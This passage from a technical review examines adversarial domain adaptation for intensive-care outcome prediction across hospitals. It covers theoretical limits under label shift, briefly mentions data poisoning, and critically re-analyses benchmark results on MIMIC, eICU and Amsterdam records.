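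The theorem still holds in this example because J has risen from 0 to 1. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved that fixing any encoder never increases the distance and never lowers J. This is because the predictors that use one encoder are a subset of those the whole network could compute, and the best in a subset cannot be better than the best in the full set. During DANN training, then, the source loss can fall and the domain classifier can fail, as intended, while the bound on target error gets worse.

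### Different death rates

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies whenever the outcome is more common at one hospital than at the other. For example, suppose that 5.5% of patients die at hospital A and 15.8% at hospital B. Both rates occur in real intensive care data.

If an encoder aligns the two hospitals perfectly, their representations have the same distribution, so the outcome predictor must flag the same share of patients, q, at both. Because 5.5% of patients die at A and 15.8% at B, the predictor's error rate is at least |q − 5.5%| at A and |q − 15.8%| at B. Whatever q is, the two error rates add up to at least 10.3 percentage points. If q is 5.5%, this minimum error falls entirely on B. A model that predicted survival for everyone would have error rates adding up to 21.3 points.

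The general theorem uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how different two distributions are that runs from 0 to 1. If D_Y is the distance between the two hospitals' outcome rates and D_Z the distance between their representations, and D_Y is at least as large as D_Z, then

e_S + e_T ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Z)²

The proof compares the true and predicted outcome rates at each hospital, then compares the predicted rates between the two hospitals. Those two predicted rates can't differ by more than the representations do. With death rates of 5.5% and 15.8% and perfect alignment, the bound is only about 0.01, a tenth of what the direct argument gives. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest. In their example with the single measurement x, the bound is 0 because the two hospitals have equal death rates, but the errors at the two hospitals sum to 1.

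The bound still holds under some natural modifications. Zhao and colleagues showed that it applies even when each hospital has its own encoder. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to CDAN, which gives the domain classifier the predictions as well as the representation.

Perfect alignment also harms calibration because it makes the average predicted risk the same at both hospitals. A model calibrated at A therefore predicts about a third of the deaths at B. A hospital that knows its own death rate can correct this.

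The floor on error matters only when alignment is nearly perfect. If an ideal domain classifier could name the right hospital for 53% of patients in a sample drawn equally from both hospitals, the shares flagged at A and B could differ by up to 6 points, and the floor would drop from 10.3 points to 4.3. At about 55% accuracy, the floor disappears. Encoders often leak more than that, as Elazar and Goldberg's did. The lower bound therefore rules out hiding the hospital completely, but it is no argument against a small λ.

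### What alignment can do to ranking

An error rate depends on the threshold for flagging a patient, but AUROC doesn't, so the lower bound on error does not directly limit AUROC. A simplified case shows how alignment can also damage the ranking of patients, which is what AUROC measures.

Let A be the source, and suppose the representation takes only two values, high and low. Suppose also that it is perfect at A, so the 5.5% of patients who die all have the high value and the survivors all have the low one. Under perfect alignment, 5.5% of B's patients have the high value too. But 15.8% of B's patients die, so at most 5.5/15.8 of them, or 35%, can have the high value. In that best case, the other 65% have the same low value as the survivors. Counting each tie as half, AUROC at B is at best 0.35 + 0.65/2, or about 0.67.

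The best case is much better when B is the source. Then 15.8% of A's patients get the high value, although only 5.5% die. The high-value group can include all the deaths and 10.9% of the survivors, for an AUROC of about 0.95. How much alignment can hurt performance therefore depends on which hospital has the labels, and transfer is harder from a hospital with few deaths to one with many.

Both figures assume that alignment matches the right patients, which the DANN objective does not guarantee. If alignment instead gave the high value only to B's survivors in the first case, AUROC at B would be about 0.47. The same mistake in the reverse direction would give an AUROC of about 0.42.

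The simplification also leaves out things that could raise AUROC at B. A real representation has many numbers per patient, and the predicted risks are graded. Some of A's survivors were very ill, and a model that gives them a moderately high risk could place B's extra deaths among them, above the healthier survivors. AUROC could then be well above 0.67. Real models are also imperfect at their source hospital and only approximately aligned. The 0.67 ceiling therefore applies to a two-valued representation and doesn't predict how a real network will perform.

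### Two experiments with digits

Zhao and colleagues looked for the conflict in practice by training DANN on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three sets of digit images with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source's training images kept rising. They conclude that training the encoder and domain classifier for too long can hurt accuracy on the target when label proportions differ.

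Other causes, such as overfitting to the source images, could produce the same curve, and these four transfers had no comparison in which the proportions matched. Whatever the cause, the practical problem remains, because finding the peak requires target labels.

Johansson and colleagues varied the label proportions directly, using the full MNIST collection as the source and removing more and more of the digits from an MNIST target. This target contains nothing that the source lacks, so a network trained only on the source should do well. DANN's accuracy fell steadily as they removed more digits. On a harder target, with digits over photographs, DANN helped when few digits were missing but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

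They then froze each DANN encoder and fitted a new output network with target labels. The resulting model was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The encoder had kept the information needed to recognise the digits, but the output network trained on the source was using it wrongly for the target. If the same holds for patient records, a hospital with some labelled patients could recover much of the lost accuracy by refitting only the outcome predictor. But digits are easy to recognise, and an encoder of patient records may keep less of the information needed to predict outcomes.

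### When the encoder merges different patients

An encoder is invertible if the original input can be worked out from the representation. An invertible encoder keeps all the information in the input, including anything that identifies the hospital, so hiding the hospital normally requires a non-invertible one. Johansson and colleagues showed that a non-invertible encoder can turn a benign difference between hospitals into a harmful one.

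Suppose some patients with low blood pressure are recovering from routine surgery and have a 2% risk of death, while others have sepsis and a 40% risk. These risks are the same at the source and target hospitals, so this is pure covariate shift. If the encoder gives both kinds of patient the same representation, patients with that representation have a 5.8% risk of death at a source where 90% of them are surgical, and a 28.6% risk at a target where only 30% are. The relationship between the representation and death therefore differs between the hospitals, even though the relationship between the measurements and death is the same.

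The problem cannot be detected during training, because measuring risk at the target hospital requires labels from that hospital. Johansson and colleagues derive their own bound, which includes the damage as an unobservable term. The term is zero if the encoder is invertible, or if the information it discards matters equally for prediction at both hospitals. They suggest adding a reconstruction loss, like the one in VRADA, to keep the encoder close to invertible.

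### Patients with no counterpart

Alignment also assumes that each hospital's patients have counterparts at the other. Suppose the source treats surgical and medical patients in equal numbers and the target is a purely surgical unit. The source has labelled examples of every kind of patient at the target, so ordinary training should work. But a DANN can match the two distributions only by spreading the target's surgical patients over the whole representation, including the part that medical patients occupy at the source.

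Standard distances between distributions are misleading here. Johansson and colleagues compared a problem in which the source covers every target case with one in which it misses some. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance, was smaller for the problem with missing cases, even though that problem may have no solution. They propose a measure that counts only the target cases where the source has little or no data. It was 0 for the fully covered problem and 0.33 for the other.

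Importance weighting, an older alternative to alignment, can be used when coverage is complete. It weights each source patient by how much more common such patients are at the target than at the source, and it leaves the representation unchanged. If some kinds of target patient are rare at the source, the weights become very large and the results erratic.

If the source hospital has no patients like those at the target, it may be impossible to tell a good model from a terrible one using the available data. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with two variables. In a hospital version, these could be lactate and the time since the last blood test, with patients dying if their lactate is above average. Staff at the source test the sickest patients most often, so high lactate always comes with a short time since the last test, whereas at the target it always comes with a long one.

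Suppose the encoder can keep only one of the two variables. Each variable on its own has the same distribution at both hospitals and predicts death perfectly at the source, so both choices reach the best possible value of the training objective. But at the target, an encoder that keeps lactate makes no errors, while one that keeps the gap between tests gets every patient wrong.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, used this ambiguity to design an attack. They proved that once the source error and the distance between representations are close to zero, the target error is almost exactly the mismatch between how the two domains link representations to labels. Training may raise or lower that mismatch, depending on the data. They reasoned that a few misleading examples could determine which happens, so they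 added poisoned images, amounting to 10% of the data, to the source. Some had false labels, some had target images blended in as watermarks, and some had correct labels but altered content. In some cases, the target accuracy of established methods dropped to almost 0%.

Hospitals are unlikely to face an attacker of this kind, and random coding errors should do far less harm than examples designed to mislead. Systematic errors are more worrying. If a hospital transfers dying patients elsewhere for their last days and therefore records them as survivors, it consistently mislabels a particular group of very ill patients.

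### The cost in class separation

Even when alignment matches the right groups, it can make patients who will die harder to separate from those who will survive. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied this loss of class separation in a DANN trained on Office-31, a benchmark of photographs of office objects from three sources. New classifiers trained with labels on the DANN's representations made more errors than those trained on an ordinary network's.

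They traced the loss to adversarial training strengthening the few directions that account for most of the variation in the representations, which the source and target shared. This came at the expense of the many weaker directions, which carry much of the detail that separates one class from another. Their remedy, batch spectral penalization, penalizes the strongest directions in each batch so that the weaker ones regain some influence.

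On these images, Chen and colleagues report an average target accuracy of 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with DANN, and 87.7% with DANN and the penalty. The loss of class separation reduced the benefit of DANN but did not eliminate it.

Their finding seems to conflict with the digit experiment, in which a classifier refitted on a frozen DANN encoder was nearly perfect. The tasks may explain the difference, since ten digits are easy to tell apart even after an encoder has lost some detail, while telling apart 31 kinds of office object requires more. Predicting death involves only two classes, but the signal is weak and spread over many measurements, so it may require more detail, as the office objects do.

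Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyzed the same weakness theoretically. They proved that low source error and alignment together guarantee well-separated classes at the source but not at the target. In their example, half of the source cases are positive but only 30% of the target cases are. A strict match therefore places some negative target cases, amounting to at least 20% of all target cases, among the positive ones. Their method relaxes the match, so that the distance is zero whenever the target's distribution is contained in the source's, and adds a loss that rewards detail in the target representations.

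### Aligning within each outcome

Under label shift, alignment would do less harm if it matched the two hospitals' representations separately for deaths and for survivors. Luo and Ren (2024) proved in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that this cannot be combined with overall alignment if the hospitals' outcome rates differ and the representations of deaths and survivors have different distributions.

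Suppose the representations of patients who die have the same distribution F at both hospitals, and those of survivors have the same distribution G. The overall distribution is then 5.5% F and 94.5% G at hospital A, and 15.8% F and 84.2% G at hospital B. The difference between these two distributions is 10.3% of the difference between F and G. They match only if F and G are identical, in which case the representation carries no information about who will die.

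A good encoder must therefore reveal a little about the hospital. If it separated deaths from survivors perfectly and represented each group the same way at both hospitals, an ideal domain classifier would still be right about 55% of the time in a balanced sample. Forcing that accuracy down to 50% would make the mortality predictions worse.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues built a method on this idea. By their definition, a representation satisfies generalized label shift if its distribution within each outcome is the same in both domains. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw data, which is unrealistic for hospitals that measure different things. Because generalized label shift requires it only of the representation, the raw records of dying patients may differ considerably between the two hospitals.

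The method weights source patients before comparing the hospitals. Each weight is the rate of that patient's outcome at the target divided by its rate at the source. With A as the source, each death counts 15.8/5.5, or 2.87 times, and each survivor counts 84.2/94.5, or 0.89 times. The weighted source then has the target's death rate, so aligning the two no longer conflicts with accurate prediction. The method also applies these weights to the outcome loss.

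A hospital that knows its death rate can calculate these weights directly. For an outcome like sepsis, whose rate may be unknown, Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from the model's own predictions. If a model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients at the source, and flags 13.7% of all patients at the target, then the target's rate r satisfies 0.60r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.137, so r is 15.8%. With several classes this becomes a system of equations, which they solve as an optimization problem because direct solutions are unstable in small samples.

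The estimate is wrong if the assumption doesn't hold. If a difference in measurement makes the model wrongly flag 8% of unaffected patients at the target instead of 5%, it flags 16.2% of all patients there, and the estimated rate is 20.4%. The method then aligns the target with a source population that has too many cases.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved error bounds under generalized label shift. The source and target errors add up to at most twice the model's highest error rate on any one outcome at the source. For the model that misses 40% of deaths, this bound is 0.80, while the actual sum is about 0.17 with death rates of 5.5% and 15.8%. The bound is loose for rare outcomes because a model can miss many deaths and still have a low overall error. A second bound limits the difference between the two errors to 0.082 for the same model, and the actual difference is 0.036.

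These guarantees require that generalized label shift already holds, and reweighted alignment does not by itself ensure it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that it does if the representation has a separate region for each outcome, shared by both hospitals, and every patient falls in the right one. A model with such a representation could already predict perfectly at the target hospital. Their result for imperfect models depends on the unknown target error. With a source error of 5% and the death rates above, it is too loose to be informative once the target error passes about 1.5%.

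On standard and artificially unbalanced tasks, the reweighted versions of DANN, CDAN and a third method did better than the originals, with the largest gains where the label proportions differed most. These results support reweighting as a correction for label shift. They are weaker evidence about measurement-process shift, which can make the same kind of patient look different at two hospitals even after training.

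### When alignment is sound

Newer theory still relies on strong assumptions. The 2026 guarantee by Jiao and colleagues for their two-stage method assumes that representations have the same distribution in both domains, and that patients with the same representation have the same probability of the outcome in both. Together these imply equal outcome rates, so the guarantee cannot apply to two hospitals with different death rates unless the data are reweighted first.

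Equal rates are not enough, as the example with the single measurement x showed. Johansson and colleagues also require that a representation exist that is both invariant and sufficient to predict the outcome at both hospitals. No such representation exists if the prediction needs the variables that differ between hospitals. Severity of illness is a likely example in intensive care, since a hospital with more deaths often has sicker patients, and hiding the hospital then hides part of the severity. Even when such a representation exists, training may find a different one that looks equally good, like the encoder that kept the gap between blood tests. Johansson and colleagues proved that the requirement is enough if the information lost in encoding always matters equally at both hospitals.

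A hospital can check some of this before using an adapted model. It usually knows its death rate, and it can look for kinds of patient that are missing from the source, which requires no outcome labels. But it must label some patients' outcomes to check whether its dying patients have the same representations as the source's dying patients. That comparison needs a large sample, since 400 labelled patients at a hospital with a death rate of 5.5% would include only about 22 deaths.

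## Tests on age groups, years and simulated shifts

Researchers can test an adapted model without labels from a second hospital by splitting one hospital's records into groups, training on one group and withholding another's labels until the final test. Because they choose how the groups differ, they know more about the cause of any drop in performance than they would when comparing two hospitals. Most of these studies split patients by age or year, or deliberately alter the data.

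### Respiratory failure in adults and children

Purushotham and colleagues tested VRADA, their variational recurrent model, on patients with acute hypoxemic respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer pass enough oxygen into the blood. The adults came from MIMIC-III and were split into four age groups: 508 patients aged 20 to 45, 1,888 aged 46 to 65, 2,394 aged 66 to 85, and 437 over 85. A fifth group consisted of 398 patients aged 19 or under from Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The task was to predict death in hospital from 20 measurements on each of the first four days. About 13.8% of the adults and 20.1% of the children died.

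The researchers tested transfer from each adult age band to every other adult band, which gave twelve transfers, and from each adult band to the children. They trained all the models on labelled source patients, and the adaptive models also used unlabelled target patients. They then scored every model on a held-out 15% of the target group.

The tests compared VRADA with six other methods. Logistic regression, AdaBoost (a combination of many small decision trees) and a feed-forward network do not use domain adaptation. The three that do are a DANN with a feed-forward encoder, R-DANN with a recurrent encoder, and the variational fair autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the data while removing a known factor such as the age group. The table gives each method's mean AUROC over the transfers.

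| Method | Gradient reversal | Adult to adult (12 transfers) | Adult to child (4 transfers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 0.618 | 0.522 |
| AdaBoost | no | 0.613 | 0.527 |
| Feed-forward network | no | 0.543 | 0.551 |
| DANN | yes | 0.544 | 0.550 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | no | 0.621 | 0.609 |
| R-DANN | yes | 0.695 | 0.590 |
| VRADA | yes | 0.725 | 0.636 |

In Purushotham and colleagues' tests, logistic regression, which does not adapt, did better than DANN in ten of the twelve adult transfers. These results don't support their conclusion that adaptation consistently beats no adaptation.

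### How much of VRADA's lead comes from the adversary

The feed-forward network is the only model in the table tested both with and without gradient reversal, so only that comparison isolates the method's effect. The two versions performed about equally. The version with gradient reversal, DANN, did better in six of the twelve adult transfers and two of the four transfers to children.

This is weak evidence against reversal, however, because both versions performed close to chance. All the deep models had eight layers, and they had only about 360 training patients when the youngest adults were the source. The networks had learned so little about predicting death that an adversary could do little to improve or worsen their predictions.

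The recurrent models did much better, but Purushotham and colleagues report no AUROC for a recurrent network without an adversary, so the gap of 0.15 between DANN and R-DANN could come entirely from the recurrent encoder. They evidently trained such networks, since the appendix shows the internal activations of both recurrent models without adversarial training.

VRADA's lead over R-DANN has a different problem. The appendix compares three ways of training VRADA on the adult transfers:

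- Joint training, the standard method, averaged 0.697.
- Pretraining the encoder to reconstruct patients from both groups, then dropping the reconstruction loss, averaged 0.700.
- The same pretraining with the reconstruction loss kept averaged 0.695.

The main results give VRADA an average of 0.725, which is higher than the average of any of its three variants because the reported score for each of the twelve transfers matches that of the best variant. Someone who had not seen the target scores would very rarely pick the best variant all twelve times, and a hospital without outcome labels could not choose this way. R-DANN had no variants to choose from. Its average of 0.695 is almost the same as that of VRADA under joint training, which beat it on seven transfers and lost on five.

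The same selection affects the other appendix results. Purushotham and colleagues tried attaching the domain classifier at all four days instead of only the last. This lowered VRADA's AUROC in ten of twelve transfers compared with the headline figures, but the average of 0.687 is only 0.010 below joint training. R-DANN was more clearly harmed. Its score fell in every transfer, and its average dropped from 0.695 to 0.619. Every patient contributed the same four days, so differing lengths of stay cannot explain the loss. Forcing the groups to match from the first day, when the model has the least data on each patient, may be too strict a constraint.

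Removing the reconstruction loss had a larger effect, lowering VRADA's average to 0.615, well below R-DANN's. Some of the apparent success of adaptation may therefore come from using unlabelled patients to learn how the measurements behave, which does not require an adversary.

The small test sets also make the results less certain. A 15% sample of the children is 60 patients, of whom about 12 died. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.60 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.19. Comparisons between two methods on the same patients are less noisy, but the sixteen transfers share only five test groups, so they are far from sixteen independent trials. The paper's standard deviations, about 1% for VRADA and 2% for R-DANN, appear to measure variation between training runs, not between samples of patients.

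Purushotham and colleagues compared only adversarial models on a second task, predicting 20 groups of diagnosis codes for 19,714 admissions. They reported that VRADA outperformed R-DANN by 1.5 to 2% on average. Averaging their table over the full target groups gives 0.590 for VRADA and 0.587 for R-DANN, and each model did better on six transfers.

As evidence that VRADA hides the age group, the VRADA paper shows two-dimensional plots in which source and target patients mix more evenly than they do for the other models. The paper does not include a test in which a new classifier is trained to predict age group from the finished representations. Elazar and Goldberg used this kind of test to recover race from an encoder that seemed to have hidden it.

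### Age groups with the missing control

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Sparse Associative Structure Alignment*, ran a comparison missing from the VRADA paper. They used 35,637 MIMIC-III records, not limited to respiratory failure, with 12 measurements and the same four adult age bands. Each network had about 72,000 adjustable weights. For predicting death in hospital, the average AUROC was 0.758 for an LSTM trained only on the source band, 0.765 for the same design with gradient reversal, and 0.772 for VRADA.

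Reversal helped in eleven of the twelve transfers, but the gains look small, at most 0.013. In this experiment, the starting network could already rank patients reasonably well.

These figures were the best of several runs, according to the extended version of the work, *Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Sparse Associative Structure Alignment* (2022). It gives average scores of 0.755 for the plain LSTM, 0.762 with reversal and 0.766 for VRADA. The benefit of reversal stayed at about 0.007, while VRADA's lead over the reversal model halved from 0.008 to 0.004.

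The choice of target age group affected scores far more than the choice of method. Cai and colleagues' plain LSTM scored between 0.77 and 0.81 when the target patients were 46 to 65, and between 0.66 and 0.69 when they were over 85. The oldest patients were the hardest to rank for every method they tested. Neither paper trained a model on labels from the target age group, so it isn't clear how much of the low score for the oldest patients came from a transfer loss that adaptation could have recovered.

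Age groups have since become a common test for new methods. The method in *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022) averaged 0.773 across MIMIC-IV age groups, compared with 0.756 for its best competitor.

### Later years at the same hospital

Models trained on past patients also face a shift as clinical practice changes. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) divided the intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Three-year periods are the finest division available because MIMIC-IV disguises exact dates to protect patients.

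Four hours after admission, the models predicted four outcomes: death within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, use of a ventilator within 24 hours, and sepsis within seven days. The models were feed-forward networks, and their input was a long list of yes-or-no features drawn from diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and bedside charts. The experiment therefore tests adversarial training on summarised records, not with a sequence encoder.

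Guo and colleagues first tested a model trained on 2008–2010 data on patients from 2017–2019. It lost the most on sepsis, where its AUROC fell by 0.090 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101). They then trained on all the data from 2008 to 2016 and compared pooled training with several methods meant to resist the shift between periods, including adversarial learning with a domain classifier that had a single 32-unit hidden layer. The domain generalization versions of these methods used only the three periods before 2017, and the unsupervised adaptation versions also used between 100 and 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting.

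Training on more recent patients raised AUROC by up to 0.049 over the 2008–2010 model. A model trained on the 2017–2019 labels beat pooled training on the earlier years by up to 0.071, and the special methods closed almost none of that gap. Some were significantly better than pooled training and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as small. They give the range of AUROC differences as −0.003 to 0.050 without stating which direction is an improvement. Since they conclude that the methods failed to produce more robust models, 0.050 is more likely a loss than a gain. The number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference.

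They also worked out what the results would mean for 100 patients entering intensive care in 2017–2019, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, if staff acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data and method | Missed cases of sepsis (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, pooled training | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, pooled training | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled recent patients, adversarial learning | 3 | 28 |
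| 2017–2019, pooled training | 4 | 23 |

Adversarial learning saved one false alarm in 100 patients over pooled training on the same years, which is well within rounding.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem on unequal outcome rates does not explain this failure. Sepsis affected about 11.2% of patients in the three earlier periods and 10.6% in the last, so perfect alignment would have imposed a minimum combined error of only 0.6 percentage points. This minimum was larger for long stays, which rose from about 30% to 35%. A more direct clue is that when Guo and colleagues chose each method's weight by its performance on held-out patients from 2014–2016, they tended to select small weights that barely affected training. Larger weights did not improve the results.

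The Boston units switched to a new record system, MetaVision, in 2008. *Evaluation of domain generalization* used only MetaVision records, so its data left out this switch, the most abrupt change known at the hospital. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) examined the switch in MIMIC-III. Models that used the raw fields of the old system failed to generalise to the new one, even though the hospital was the same. The remedy was to have experts map the raw fields onto shared clinical concepts, so that two codes for the same measurement became one input. A change of record system is a measurement-process shift, and this one could be corrected without adversarial training because the experts knew what had changed.

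### Simulated shifts

Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018), in *Can Deep Clinical Models Handle Real-World Domain Shifts?*, built fourteen artificial shifts from MIMIC-III, using 17 measurements per patient. Each task was to detect whether a patient had any of a chosen set of diseases. They chose the sets with an algorithm that groups diseases by how strongly they depend on one another across patients, and in some scenarios the target contained a group that the source did not. Other scenarios separated patients by age, sex or ethnicity, changed how the time series were sampled, deleted measurements, or deliberately mislabelled source patients.

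The encoder was a convolutional network, and the adaptation method was VADA, which adds two penalties to a DANN. One encourages confident predictions for target patients, and the other discourages predictions from changing when the input changes slightly. The researchers set the weights of the domain term and both penalties to 0.01 in all scenarios and did not tune them.

Besides AUROC, they report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares yes-or-no predictions with the actual outcomes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the outcome.

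| Shift from source to target | AUROC, source only | AUROC, VADA | MCC, source only | MCC, VADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diseases, respiratory source | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| New diseases, cerebral source | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Different sampling | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 10% of source labels flipped | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 20% of source labels flipped | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
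| Older to younger | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Older to younger, with tampered target data | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Younger to older | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Male to female | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Female to male | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| White to minority | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Two diseases to one | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Two diseases to one, with missing measurements | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
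| One disease to two | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Adaptation raised AUROC in eight scenarios, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one, with an average gain of 0.015. It helped most when the sampling changed and when the source patients had one disease and the target patients had two. It failed when the target contained new diseases, when the age groups differed, and when a fifth of the source labels were wrong.

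The new-disease failures fit the theory, since the source data has no comparable patients to align with the new ones. The age scenarios are harder to interpret because the researchers also added diseases to the target's detection list when new correlations appeared there, so both the patients and the meaning of the label changed in those two rows.

MCC rose in eleven scenarios, including both plain age transfers, where AUROC fell slightly. A method can raise MCC without ranking patients better if it moves predicted risks to a better position relative to the cut-off. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting the threshold, which a hospital could do far more simply with a small labelled sample.

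The label-flipping results suggest that the table is noisy. In the respiratory scenario, VADA scored 0.73 with correct labels, 0.76 with 10% of them wrong and 0.62 with 20% wrong. A small share of wrong labels sometimes helps a network by discouraging it from memorising, but a swing of this size more likely reflects variation between training runs, and Thiagarajan and colleagues give no intervals. They also report no results for plain DANN, so it is unclear whether the gains come from gradient reversal or from VADA's two extra penalties.

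Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, added simulated shifts to real ones. They predicted in-hospital death for 30,680 eICU patients, training on three regions of the United States and testing on the South. Without a simulated shift, pooled training scored 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a network trained on the South's own data. There was therefore no drop in performance for the seven other methods to correct, and strengthening their invariance terms could lower accuracy.

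They then gave the network a misleading extra input, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. It was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but for only 10% in the South. Pooled training relied on this input, and its AUROC fell to 0.305, much worse than guessing. The best of the other methods reached 0.400. When the input was right for about 60%, 50% and 40% of training patients, pooled training barely used it and scored 0.865, which left the other methods little room to improve.

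Choosing among trained models with a modest labelled sample from somewhere closer to the target improved results several times more than changing the training method did. The sample came from hospitals with no recorded region, where the researchers had set the extra input to be right half the time. Selecting models on these patients, instead of on held-out patients from the training regions, raised the score for pooled training from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best of the other methods reached 0.733.

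None of the eight methods used gradient reversal. The most similar one was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of representations across regions. It scored 0.359 and 0.689 under the two ways of choosing.

### From a chosen shift to a new hospital

A simulated shift can show what causes a loss in performance. When Thiagarajan and colleagues deleted several measurements from their target patients, the unadapted network's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.62, and only the deletion or random variation in training could explain the drop. Two real hospitals differ in their patients, outcome rates and measuring habits all at once, so comparing them can't separate these causes in the same way.

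Patients in one hospital share a laboratory, monitors and staff, so splitting them by age leaves out most of the differences in local practice that gradient reversal is meant to remove. A domain classifier that separates 30-year-olds from 90-year-olds relies mainly on differences in physiology and illness. Age is also a strong predictor of death in intensive care, so removing it takes useful information from the model, whereas removing a hospital's charting habits might not. A small gain across age groups could therefore understate the benefit of reversal between hospitals. It could also overstate it, because every age group at one hospital has much the same pattern of missing data.

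Artificial gaps are also simpler than real ones. Thiagarajan and colleagues replaced the same measurements with zeros for every target patient, whereas real gaps often depend on how ill the patient is and on local practice.

The transfer from adults to children is the only one in these studies between two named hospitals, and the patients' ages, the hospital and the death rate all change at once. VRADA had the highest score on this transfer, 0.636, but the test group had only 60 children. Purushotham and colleagues also had no data on adults in Los Angeles or children in Boston, so they could not separate the effect of age from that of the hospital.

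## Adapting to a second hospital without its outcome labels

Ganin and colleagues designed gradient reversal for a target with unlabelled data. Testing that setting in medicine requires labelled records from two hospitals, with one hospital's labels hidden until the final scoring. Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang did this with records from Boston (MIMIC-IV) and Amsterdam (AmsterdamUMCdb) in *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series*. Their method, CLUDA, combines gradient reversal with contrastive learning. They compared it with ten other adaptation methods and with a network trained without adaptation.

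### Boston and Amsterdam

The data cover 49,351 intensive care stays in Boston and 19,840 in Amsterdam. About 10.0% of the Boston patients and 8.6% of the Amsterdam patients died, so there was little label shift in mortality. Stays were longer in Amsterdam, at 100 hours on average against 72. The networks read an hourly grid of 41 measurements, going back at most 48 hours, and make a new prediction every hour from the fourth hour after admission. There were three tasks:

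- Decompensation: will the patient die within the next 24 hours?
- Mortality: will the patient die during this stay in intensive care?
- Length of stay: which of ten ranges does the remaining time in intensive care fall into?

The first two tasks use AUROC. The third uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between predicted and actual ranges and gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

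The table shows mean scores at the target hospital over ten training runs. The oracle is the unadapted network trained on the target hospital's labels. All the methods use the same convolutional encoder except VRADA, which uses a recurrent one.

| Task and direction | No adaptation | VRADA | CoDATS | CDAN | CLUDA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompensation, Boston to Amsterdam | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.791 | 0.813 |
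| Decompensation, Amsterdam to Boston | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Mortality, Boston to Amsterdam | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.721 |
| Mortality, Amsterdam to Boston | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.831 |
| Length of stay, Boston to Amsterdam (kappa) | 0.169 | 0.161 | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.202 | 0.246 |
| Length of stay, Amsterdam to Boston (kappa) | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.178 |

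The three plain adversarial methods, VRADA, CoDATS and CDAN, helped most when models for predicting decompensation were transferred from Amsterdam to Boston. They gained 0.017 to 0.019 there, about a fifth of the gap to the oracle. Deep CORAL, which matches simple statistics of the representations and has no domain classifier, reached 0.768, so the gain was not specific to adversarial training.

The three methods changed the score by −0.003 to +0.002 for decompensation in the other direction, and by −0.002 to +0.004 for mortality from Amsterdam to Boston. For mortality from Boston to Amsterdam, VRADA gained 0.017 and CoDATS lost 0.001. VRADA's different encoder may explain its lead.

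When adapting from Boston to Amsterdam, all three methods predicted length of stay worse than no adaptation, which is called negative transfer. CDAN's kappa fell from 0.169 to 0.138. One likely cause is label shift, since Boston patients leave intensive care sooner. Zhao and colleagues proved that alignment conflicts with accurate prediction when the label distributions differ in this way. But the same methods did little harm when adapting from Amsterdam to Boston, so label shift can't be the whole explanation.

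In some transfers, adaptation had little loss to recover. The Boston network scored 0.709 for mortality in Amsterdam, only 0.012 below the oracle, the network trained there. CLUDA and VRADA both beat that oracle, which is possible because the Boston training set had 34,290 patients and the Amsterdam one 13,802. Ozyurt and colleagues express gains as a percentage of the gap to the oracle, so CLUDA's gain of 0.030 appears as 250%.

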